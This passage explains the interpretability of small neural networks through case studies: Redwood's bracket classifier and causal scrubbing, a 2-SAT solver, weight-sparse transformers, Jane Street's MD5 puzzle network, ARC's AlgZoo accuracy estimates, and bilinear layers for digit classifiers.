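The network's output is computed from a single position, called the readout position, which is usually the first or the last. Locating a concept therefore means finding both a layer and a position. A concept can be decodable at one position in an early layer but absent from the readout position until a later attention head copies it there. Probing only the readout position would make the concept seem to appear later than it does.

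### Balanced brackets

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer that classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The network correctly classified 99.99 per cent of randomly generated strings.

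The researchers believe that it works from right to left and tracks a proportion. Let p_i be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end. A string is balanced if p_1 is exactly 0.5 and no p_i is above 0.5. They call the second condition the horizon test. Here are two short strings:

| string | p_1 | p_2 | p_3 | p_4 | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | balanced |
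|)( | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | unbalanced |

Both strings have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and start with an opening bracket. The second fails the horizon test at position 4, where the last bracket opens and nothing closes it.

A proportion suits a transformer better than a running count because the weights in an attention head add up to 1, so the head computes averages. The equal-count test still needs a nonlinear step because strings with equal counts have a middle value of p_1, just as the XOR pattern has the middle value of h1.

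The researchers assigned a function to each important component. "Head 2.1" means head 1 in layer 2, counting both from 0. The network takes its answer from a start marker at position 0, and the brackets start at position 1.

| component | job |
|---|---|
| head 0.0 | computes p_i at every position |
| MLPs in layers 0 and 1 | turn the proportions into test results |
| heads 1.0 and 2.0 | copy the equal-count result from position 1 to position 0 |
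| head 2.1 | combines the horizon results from all positions at position 0 |

Head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current position and all later ones. It writes almost exactly opposite vectors for opening and closing brackets (cosine similarity −0.995), so the average at position i is close to

(2p_i − 1)·d,

where d is a fixed direction. This is zero when the two kinds of bracket are equally common. The researchers derived the formula for positions that hold an opening bracket. Those are enough for the horizon test, because, reading from the right, p can first rise above 0.5 only at an opening bracket.

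The network also tests separately whether the first bracket opens. This test is redundant. If a string of n brackets has equal counts but starts with a closing bracket, n/2 of the remaining n − 1 brackets are opening ones, which is more than half, so the string already fails the horizon test at position 2. The evidence for the test is a measurement of how far head 2.0 pushed the output towards "balanced". If the head's effect depended only on the equal-count result, it would have pushed that way on every string with equal counts. It pushed the other way on many of them, including strings that start with a closing bracket, such as ")(()". The first-bracket test doesn't fully explain this, because head 2.0 also pushed towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that have equal counts and start with an opening bracket but fail the horizon test.

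### What the swaps revealed about the bracket network

The researchers tested successive versions of the explanation with causal scrubbing. For each string, they replaced the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 with outputs from random strings that had the same equal-count result, and they replaced the output of head 2.1 with one from a random string that had the same horizon result. They took everything else that fed directly into the answer from an unrelated string.

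| explanation | loss | loss recovered (%) | accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads 1.0 and 2.0 test equal counts, head 2.1 tests the horizon | 0.52 | 88 | 88 |
| the same, with the first-bracket test added to 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.30 | 93 | 91 |
| also, 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0 at position 1 | 0.55 | 88 | 87 |
| second row, with a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 77 | 85 |
| the same, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84 | 88 |
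| both pathways in detail | 1.22 | 72 | 82 |

Adding the first-bracket test halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. Without the test, a swap could give a balanced string the output of head 2.0 from a string like ")(()", which pushes the classifier towards "unbalanced". The researchers admit that they would not have noticed the mistake from the first score, 88 per cent. The wrong concept and the right one agree on most strings, so swaps based on the wrong one usually have little effect.

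The 88 per cent in the third row is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that head 0.0 supplies the equal-count result. When the researchers gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 the output of head 0.0 on a completely random string, the score was 84 per cent, only four points lower.

Splitting the horizon test by position hurt performance the most. Each position could now receive its vector from a different string, up to 40 in all, and head 2.1 outputs "unbalanced" if it detects a failure at any of them. If 2 per cent of the replacement vectors contained stray evidence of imbalance, the chance that at least one of 40 did would be 1 − 0.98^40, or 55 per cent. The scrubbed network classified far too many balanced strings as unbalanced, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings.

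The stray evidence came partly from head 0.0, which gives some attention to earlier positions as well as later ones. The researchers therefore replaced p_i with

p_adj = b·(share of opening brackets before i) + (1 − b)·p_i,

where b is the proportion of attention that goes to earlier positions. They estimated b for each position and string length. In the string "))))(", p_5 is 1, a clear failure. But if b were 0.6, p_adj would be only 0.4 and the string would pass the horizon test at that position. This does not lead to a wrong answer, because the string also fails the equal-count test. The researchers proved that the two versions of the horizon test agree on every string with equal counts, so the adjusted explanation still classifies every string correctly. It raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent, mostly because it excluded replacement vectors that had passed the original test despite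 an excess of opening brackets earlier in their strings.

The researchers went back to the unadjusted proportion, specified which parts of each position's vector carried the horizon result, and drew those parts from separate strings. The score again rose from 77 to 84 per cent, although the more specific explanation should have been harder to satisfy. This increase was also undeserved, because mixing parts from several strings had diluted the stray evidence in each of them. The researchers suggest letting an adversary decide which parts must come from the same string, which would bring the score back to 77 per cent.

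The final 72 per cent also needs a better baseline. Because 26 per cent of the strings were balanced, a classifier that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.57. The complete explanation does much worse, with a loss of 1.22. Its percentage looks respectable only because the comparison is with shuffled labels, where this very confident network has a loss of 4.30. The researchers later acknowledged the problem but still consider the result meaningful, because the scrubbed network is heavily penalised for being confident and wrong, and rescaling its outputs would probably bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The accuracy of 82 per cent gives them some support, since always answering "unbalanced" would score 74 per cent.

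The division of labour among the last heads is well supported, but the account of how they get their inputs is incomplete. It probably omits head 1.1, which seems to detect some horizon failures and pass that information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. The explanation also covers only random strings, although the training data also included some strings designed to fool other models. Theory suggests that networks can learn to classify brackets in many ways, so another network trained on the same strings might divide the work differently.

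### Palindromes and a missing head

Even a vague explanation can pass causal scrubbing. Acelas devised a test that leaves less room for vagueness by having solvers build part of the network themselves. The test uses a palindrome classifier trained by Callum McDougall, which has two layers with two heads each. Its input has 22 positions: a start marker, 20 tokens and an end marker. If the positions are numbered from 0, the mirror of position i is 21 − i, so there are ten pairs to compare, from 1 and 20 to 10 and 11.

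A first-layer head whose attention depends only on position can bring each pair together. Position 15 attends to position 6, position 16 to position 5, and so on. If the head copies the mirror token into the later position, that position has information about both tokens.

Deciding whether they match is harder, because equality is the opposite of XOR. Suppose the tokens are whole numbers and the first-layer head subtracts the mirror number from the one already at position 15. That position then holds 0 if the pair matches, and either a positive number (5 − 3 = 2) or a negative one (3 − 5 = −2) if it doesn't, so no single threshold separates matches from mismatches. In the second layer, one head at the end marker can attend to any position with a positive difference, and another to any position with a negative one. If there is no such position, the head attends to the start marker instead.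 The network outputs "palindrome" only if both heads attend to the start marker. This is one workable design, and the trained network may compare the numbers differently.

For the challenge, Acelas set every weight in one of the first-layer heads to zero. Solvers must write replacement weights by hand, without using gradient descent or looking at the original weights, and a program scores the repaired network on held-out sequences. A solver has to work out which positions the missing head should attend to, what it should copy, and in which direction it should write the result so that the second layer can use it. In the design above, a head that copied the mirror number with the wrong sign would leave 5 + 5 = 10 at a matching pair, and the second layer would treat it as a mismatch. But someone can correctly predict that ablating a head will hurt accuracy without knowing any of this.

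A solver could repair the network perfectly without rediscovering the original head. The original network misclassified certain kinds of sequence, and Acelas reports that a better head could make it perfect. A successful solver must understand what the surviving heads require, but can supply it differently from the trained head. The ban on gradient descent also allows other automatic methods, such as solving equations for the weights, which would take less understanding than choosing them one by one.

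### 2-SAT

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, explained a network with a more complicated rule. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each saying that at least one of two conditions holds, where a condition is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. For example,

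(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b)

is satisfiable, because it is true when a and b are both true. Adding the clause (not a or not b) rules out that assignment as well and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

The network was a two-layer transformer that classified formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly. Each clause took up four positions: an opening bracket, two conditions and a closing bracket. Each formula ended with a colon, and the network gave its answer at that position.

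The attention patterns alone suggested what the first layer does. The second condition of each clause attended mainly to itself and the condition just before it, so its position held information about the whole clause. In the second layer, the colon attended mainly to those positions. Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses. To check that this did not depend on their choice of examples, they also calculated the expected attention over random conditions and a worst case, and found the same behaviour.

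Attention patterns show which tokens a head combines, which explains most of what a parser does. In the second layer, however, they show only that attention combines the clauses at the colon, not how the network determines whether the clauses are compatible. The direct effect of attention on the output also varied little from formula to formula. The decision therefore had to come from the 512-neuron MLP at the colon.

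Only 34 of these neurons mattered. Each had a positive output weight, so it could only push the answer towards "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues noticed that a neuron's average activation depended heavily on which assignments satisfied the formula. With five variables there are only 2^5 = 32 assignments, and the neurons together seemed to try them all. There are much faster algorithms for 2-SAT, but they aren't necessary for so few variables. With 20 variables, the network would have had to cover about a million assignments.

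The simplest description of a neuron is a list of assignments, any of which activates the neuron if it satisfies the formula. But some assignments made certain neurons less active, which such a list can't express. Palumbo and colleagues therefore trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict whether its activation would be above 0.5. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions of the form "does this assignment satisfy the formula?", where each answer determines the next question. In the last step of the explanation, the answer is "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons is strongly active.

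### Checking each step of the 2-SAT explanation

To check the explanation, Palumbo and colleagues drew up four conditions, which they call axioms. They need two translations, one from activations to symbols (such as a list of clauses) and one from symbols back to activations. The axioms then require that, on nearly all inputs:

1. Running the explanation from the start gives the same symbols as the network at every step.
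2. Each step of the explanation gives the right symbols when it starts from the network's own state.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to some point with the explanation leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any one step leaves the final answer unchanged.

The first condition is stricter than the second because errors can accumulate. Three steps that are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs could together be wrong on 15 per cent. The third and fourth conditions are interventions that test whether the rest of the network can use what the explanation supplies.

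The error rates in the table are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence. The cumulative and single-step versions of each check gave the same figures for these parts of the explanation.

| part of the explanation | wrong symbols (%) | changed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| first layer as a list of clauses | 0.004 | 4.2 |
| hidden neurons as decision trees | 18.2 | 1.3 |
| hidden neurons as lists of assignments | 30.9 | 0.3 |

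The first layer's clauses were right on every test formula when "a or b" and "b or a" counted as the same clause. Requiring the same order raised the error rate to 85 per cent, but order doesn't affect whether a formula is satisfiable. Replacing the layer still changed 4.2 per cent of answers. The replacement used an average vector at the colon and ignored any influence of earlier clauses on later ones, so at least one of these simplifications must matter for some formulas.

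In the second and third rows, decision trees predict the neurons' states more accurately, but the simpler lists preserve more of the network's answers. The lists may do so well because they describe the task rather than the network. If together they cover all 32 assignments, taking the OR of their results solves 2-SAT correctly. A perfect solver's answers would differ from this network's only when the network was wrong, on about 0.24 per cent of formulas, which is close to the 0.3 per cent in the table. If Palumbo and colleagues had compared only final answers, they would have had little reason to prefer the trees.

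The 18.2 per cent error rate is also less severe than it seems, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as an error. If the mistakes were independent, each tree would be wrong on only about 0.6 per cent of formulas.

Translating the symbols back into activations is the weakest part of the check. Palumbo and colleagues set every active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold they had used to define "active". Without this boost, the replacement changed up to 24.9 per cent of answers with the trees and 13.5 per cent with the lists. The on-off description therefore omits information in the size of the activations, and the boost compensates by putting the neurons in a state that real formulas may not produce. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as a minimum and do not claim that satisfying them guarantees a correct explanation.

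### Networks trained to have few connections

The networks above had ordinary training, which doesn't limit how many connections a neuron uses. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. These networks predict the next token, but they act as classifiers when only two continuations are plausible. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks of this kind.

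For each task, they mean-ablated parts of the model to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task without the rest. They measured a circuit's size in nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel (one number in a query, key or value), or a point where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. At equal task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

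One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The type can be decoded at the opening mark from the first layer, but it reaches the final position only through this head.

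Gao and colleagues found that keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and that removing it severely damaged performance. They also checked their descriptions of individual nodes with activation patching. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The others serve different purposes, and some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

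In a second task, which resembles Redwood's, the network has to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues describe this circuit as having 7 nodes and 4 edges.

The explanation predicts specific mistakes. One opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2, so a threshold between these values separates a flat list from a nested one. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the network should mistake it for a flat list. The full network did make this error on long nested lists. An extra opening bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and Gao and colleagues used one to make the network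 close a flat list with two brackets. Redwood's network also averages over brackets, but it subtracts closing brackets from opening ones, so its threshold stays at 0.5 whatever the length of the string.

These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's small size, which depends partly on what one counts. Gao and colleagues merged some redundant components by hand. They also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them. They did not apply causal scrubbing, although they say some version of it is ultimately necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

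Sparse training also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability, and a circuit in a sparse network may not exist in an ordinary one. To look for a connection, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with linear maps to translate changes in one model's activations into changes in the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect, and they call the whole comparison preliminary.

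## Reading the decision directly from the weights

Researchers studied the sequence classifiers by running each network on many inputs and observing or altering its activations. Explanations based on these experiments can fail on inputs nobody tried. But a network's parameters (its weights and biases) determine its output on every input, so in principle researchers could work out its behaviour from them without running it. This is sometimes easy for a single step but usually very hard for a complete network, even a small one.

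### An easy decision after a hard computation

In a 2026 post, Jane Street, a trading firm, describes a puzzle network that its staff built by hand. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost every text. Solvers received all the weights and had to work out what the network did. The post follows one solver, a university student called Alex. Alex saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so the network could not have come from ordinary training.

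Alex started with the last two layers. The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons, three for each of 16 bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255). Its biases contain 16 reference bytes. If d is the difference between a byte and its reference, the three neurons and their output weights compute

ReLU(d − 1) − 2·ReLU(d) + ReLU(d + 1).

| d | ReLU(d − 1) | −2·ReLU(d) | ReLU(d + 1) | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
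| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

For whole numbers, the sum is 1 when the byte equals its reference and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds the 16 results and a bias of −15, so its total is positive only if all 16 bytes match.

The XOR network uses the same test to check whether exactly one switch is on. If d is x1 + x2 − 1, then ReLU(d + 1) is h1 and ReLU(d) is h2. The third neuron, ReLU(d − 1), would always be 0 with only two switches.

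Alex now knew which 16 bytes would make the network output 1, but not how the earlier layers produced those bytes from a text. He spent days trying to find out. First he converted the network into a system of equations with whole-number unknowns and merged redundant neurons, reducing about 2 million nodes to 75,000. The solver he ran on this system never finished. Next he worked out each neuron's possible range of values and rewrote the problem with 200,000 true-or-false variables. A different solver cut these to 20,000 in a day, then made no further progress.

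Alex reasoned that the puzzle's designer had probably chosen a function that is hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn a text into a fixed number of bytes, are the standard example. The layer widths also followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, which suggested the repeated blocks of a hash function. Alex ran some texts through the network, compared the bytes it computed with the results of several common hash functions, and found that they matched those of MD5.

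Alex identified the main computation by guessing and testing the guess on examples, but the guess was slightly wrong. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network's bytes differ from MD5's. He traced the difference by matching neurons to the variables in MD5, and found a mistake in the first seven layers, which record the length of the text. A length of 384 bits should be stored as the bytes 128 and 1, because 128 + 1·256 = 384, but the network puts 384 in the first position and 0 in the second. Jane Street had not intended this, so even the people who set every weight had an inaccurate explanation of the network.

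Knowing about MD5 did not directly solve the puzzle either, because MD5 is hard to reverse. Alex found the text by trying pairs of English words until one produced the right bytes. Even with a complete explanation of a network, finding an input that gives a particular output can be as hard as before.

### Predicting accuracy without sampling

Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights or a designer whose intentions an investigator can guess. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, meant as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. Under ARC's unusual definition, explaining why a network performs well requires a "mechanistic estimate" of its performance, derived from the network's structure rather than from its results on a sample of inputs.

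ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how sampling and mechanistic estimates differ. Suppose that a network has n on-off inputs and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2^n, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 inputs to the rest. To justify a mechanistic estimate of 1, the investigator would have to find out why the network always outputs 1.

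Sampling is easy, but it is almost useless for rare events. If an output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, we can calculate from the structure that its probability is 10^−18, while sampling would need around 10^18 runs to find it once. Jane Street's network depends on an even rarer event. If the 16 bytes behave like random numbers, they all match their references for about one text in 256^16, or 3 × 10^38, so anyone who sampled texts at random would conclude that the network always outputs 0.

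### A network with ten parameters

Of the AlgZoo networks, ARC has most studied the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The numbers are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0. These networks are recurrent, meaning they process the sequence one number at a time, using the same weights at each step. The hidden neurons receive the new number and their own activations from the previous step.

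The smallest of these networks has two hidden neurons and handles sequences of two numbers, x0 and x1. The second-largest is then simply the smaller one. Rescaling the neurons, which does not alter what the network computes, gives the first neuron an input weight of 1 and the second an input weight of −1. If p and q are their activations after the first number, and p′ and q′ are their activations after the second, then

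- p = ReLU(x0)
- q = ReLU(−x0)
- p′ = ReLU(x1 − a·p + b·q)
- q′ = ReLU(−x1 + c·p − e·q)

The logit difference, in favour of the second position, is r·q′ − s·p′, where r and s are positive.

If a, b, c and e were all exactly 1, p′ would be ReLU(x1 − x0) and q′ would be ReLU(x0 − x1). Only one neuron would be active at the end, and it would show which number was smaller. ARC built this version by hand, and it is always right.

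In the trained network, a and e are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. When x0 is positive,

- p′ = ReLU(x1 − a·x0)
- q′ = ReLU(c·x0 − x1)

If x1 is below a·x0, only q′ is active and the network correctly outputs the second position. If x1 is above c·x0, only p′ is active and the network correctly outputs the first. Between these limits both are active, and the logit difference is

(r·c + s·a)·x0 − (r + s)·x1.

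The network is always right in this region if the two coefficients are equal. The individual weights don't have to be 1; a = 0.8 and c = 1.2 would work if r and s were equal. In the trained network, the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The calculation for negative x0 is the same, with b and e in place of a and c.

The network therefore switches its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from x1 = x0, and it is wrong about inputs between the two lines. A difference of 1/2,048 in slope tilts the line by about 1/4,096 of a radian. There is one such gap for positive x0 and another for negative x0, which makes 1/2,048 of a radian in total. Every direction from the origin is equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is the gaps' share of a full circle:

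(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

### Two standards for an explanation

ARC has two ways to judge an estimate like this. The more practical one compares its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is A, the expected squared error after N random runs is

A·(1 − A)/N.

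For the ten-parameter network, a handful of calculations gave the accuracy to within one part in 13,000, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. A method could be right about one network by luck, so ARC adds noise to the network's weights to make many variants of it and averages the method's squared error over them.

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Each fact that the investigator has to check in the weights adds to the total surprise, which is measured in bits. A fact that had an even chance of being false adds one bit. Any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy after the explanation adds more. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which roughly measures how much training had to narrow down the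 possible weights.

For the ten-parameter network the costs are:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and whether each of a, b, c and e is above or below 1
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in the four regions where only one neuron is active
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, each to one part in 2^11

The total is about 40 bits. ARC considers this a plausible match for the optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But nobody measured the optimisation separately, so the conclusion that ARC fully understands this network rests partly on judgement.

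Surprise accounting also gives a reason not to accept a complete truth table as an explanation. Without h3, a version of the XOR network that detects when exactly one of ten switches is on needs only 25 numbers, including the threshold, or 400 bits at 16 bits each. Checking its answer for each of the 1,024 settings would take 1,024 bits, far more than training could have put into the weights. The table lists the network's answers but doesn't explain the pattern in them.

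The analysis of the ten-parameter network was itself close to brute force, because it checked every region in which the network behaves linearly, and there were only six. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so the same approach soon fails both standards as networks get deeper.

### From 32 parameters to 432

| parameters | hidden neurons | sequence length | accuracy (%) | accuracy of ARC's hand-built version (%) |
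|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5 | 99.99 |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3 | 99 |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy using different amounts of computation, and these roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" understand this network, but they are less sure about it than about the smaller one.

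The network with 432 parameters has too many regions for this. ARC instead looked for small groups of neurons with a recognisable function. Neurons 2 and 4 form the clearest group, because other neurons have almost no influence on them. If n2 and n4 are their activations before a number x arrives, their new activations are approximately

- neuron 2: ReLU(n2 + n4)
- neuron 4: ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

Both start at 0. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, they go through these values:

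| number | neuron 2 | neuron 4 | sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 is the largest number before the current one, and neuron 4 is the amount by which the current number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is therefore the largest number so far. Negative numbers don't change the sum, because neither neuron can fall below 0.

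Three other neurons build on this pair. The new activation of neuron 6 is approximately ReLU(n2 − x). When the 2 arrives at the end of the sequence, n2 is still 3, so neuron 6 becomes 3 − 2 = 1. Neuron 6 ignores the number just before the current one, takes the largest of the other numbers so far, and subtracts the current number. Here it ignores 5, the largest number in the sequence, so it subtracts from 3, the second-largest. Neuron 7 does the same without ignoring any number, and neuron 1 instead ignores the number two places before the current one.

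A network with all ten of these leave-one-out maxima would have most of what it needs for the task, because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then becomes the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand on this principle that is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. The approximations also become less accurate for neurons that depend on many others.

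This partial account is not yet an explanation by ARC's definition, because it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The standard is fairly modest. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 random runs take about 2.9 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy equally well from the weights with the same amount of computation, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

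### Readers' attempts and later progress

Several readers took up the challenge. Martin Keane reported that zeroing almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy. He also found that the network makes no mistakes when every input except the two largest is set to 0, so its errors seem to come from interference by the other eight inputs.

The ablation result makes it unlikely that the network relies on only a few neurons, but it doesn't mean that every neuron has its own function. In a recurrent network, damage to one neuron spreads to others with each step. For example, zeroing neuron 4 at every step would also keep neuron 2 at 0, which would deprive neurons 1, 6 and 7 of the maximum they depend on.

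Another reader found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest occurred. This fits ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the second-largest number only when the largest occurred at the ignored position.

Keane later found that the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable pattern after a large number arrives. If the pattern is known, the remaining steps combine into a single linear map. Each possible pair of positions for the largest and second-largest numbers has its own map, 90 in all. When the second-largest number comes before the largest, a single direction accounts for about nine tenths of the variation in the logits. When it comes after, three directions are needed to account for slightly more than that. This description is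 much simpler than the full network, but Keane found much of the structure by running the network, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive it from the weights.

ARC's own progress since then has been on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output on random inputs without running the network on any of them. The method starts from the known statistics of the inputs, such as their means and how they vary together, and calculates approximate statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, and it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the calculations. It often took longer to run, because ARC had not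 optimised the code.

This method doesn't solve the 432-parameter network, because it relies on random weights. In a random network, the activations stay close to a bell-shaped distribution, and the method only has to track the simplest departures from it. Training can make much more complicated departures important. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary ones, even with random weights, because they apply the same weights at every step.

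### Small networks that classify digits

Handwritten digits don't follow exact rules as ARC's tasks do, but a digit classifier without a hidden layer is still easy to explain. Each class has one weight per pixel, and each pixel counts for or against the class. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the company's interpretability researchers tried and failed to explain networks only slightly larger, with one to three hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. They had expected this to be easier than explaining a language model.

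The researchers used dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to look for features that are active only a few at a time. Many of the features were templates for whole digits, with several templates for different ways of drawing the same digit. The templates' output weights also raised the probability of the matching digit, such as 0 for a template of a 0. The researchers found no features for parts of digits, such as loops or straight lines.

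Comparing an image with many templates would be a sensible strategy for such a network. It would also extend what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found in Casper's image classifier, which needed only one template and its inverse. But Anthropic's researchers could not tell whether the templates were part of the network's mechanism or just groups of similar images. They found no number of features beyond which adding more stopped improving the reconstruction of the activations. They had hoped to find one because it would have suggested a natural number of templates. Accurate reconstruction required either about as many features as there were images or many features active at once.

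The doubt is hard to remove because dictionary learning works from activations on a particular set of images. If the images fall into groups, the activations probably will too, whatever the network does with them. Analyzing the weights alone would avoid this problem, but the ReLU makes that difficult because different images activate different neurons.

### Replacing the ReLU

One response is to change the network. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums instead of passing one through a ReLU:

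activation = (w·x)·(v·x).

No neuron switches on or off, so the same formula applies to every input. Each class score is a sum over pairs of inputs,

score = Σ Q_ij·x_i·x_j,

where the matrix Q comes directly from the weights. Because Q can be made symmetric without changing the score, a standard calculation called eigendecomposition rewrites the score as

score = Σ λ_k·(v_k·x)²,

where the directions v_k (the eigenvectors) are perpendicular to one another and each λ_k (an eigenvalue) shows how strongly its direction counts for or against the class.

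XOR shows the advantage. Suppose that one neuron computes x1·(x1 − 2·x2), another computes x2·x2, and the output is their sum. On the four inputs, the first neuron is 0, 0, 1, −1 and the second is 0, 1, 0, 1, so neither resembles XOR. But the sum is

x1² − 2·x1·x2 + x2² = (x1 − x2)²,

which is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. The matrix Q has 1s on its diagonal and −1s elsewhere. It has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding direction is the difference between the switches. Any other pair of bilinear neurons with the same Q would give the same result, so the analysis does not depend on how the neurons divide the work.

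Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The strongest directions looked like strokes or typical examples of the digit. For the digit 5, two of them responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in different positions. Keeping only a few directions per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent. The strongest directions were similar in networks trained from different random starting points, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

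They tested whether these directions matter by building patterns from the weights and adding them to images. A pattern meant to make the network classify images as 3s lowered accuracy much more than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and in many of the errors, the network classified the image as a 3. In a network trained without added noise, some directions relied on edge pixels that are almost always blank, a sign of overfitting. A pattern confined to those pixels could also cause errors.

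They also trained a bilinear network on Casper's secret rule for images, which was public by then. Only one eigenvalue was large, and its direction was a picture of the "1" that defined the rule. The network squares an image's match with this picture, so images that resemble the "1" and images that resemble its inverse both score high, and a negative bias sets the threshold. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had needed the images, a hint and many experiments to find this rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the method does not work on Casper's original network, and because a rule that accepts both extremes of a single quantity is almost ideal for a squared term.

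Bilinear layers perform nearly as well in language models as the layers now in common use, but they are harder to analyze there because the analysis has to start from a meaningful output. A single-layer classifier has its class scores. For layers deep inside a language model, Pearce and colleagues had to take the outputs from sparse autoencoders, which makes the analysis depend on a dataset again. The eigenvectors may also not always be meaningful, because they have to be perpendicular to each other and a network's concepts may not be.

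### Approximating a ReLU network

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximate a trained ReLU network with a simpler function and leave the network itself unchanged. They derive formulas for the linear or quadratic function that best matches the network's output when the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution. An investigator can then analyse the quadratic approximation in the same way as a bilinear layer.

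For a digit classifier with one hidden layer, a quadratic function explained more than 95 per cent of the variance in the output. This is high for a kind of network that Anthropic's researchers had failed to interpret, but the function was not derived from the weights alone. The exact formula required too much computation for realistic inputs, so Belrose and Rigg fine-tuned the quadratic function on artificial images with the same averages and correlations as the real digits. The unexplained variance could also matter a great deal for images close to the boundary between two classes.

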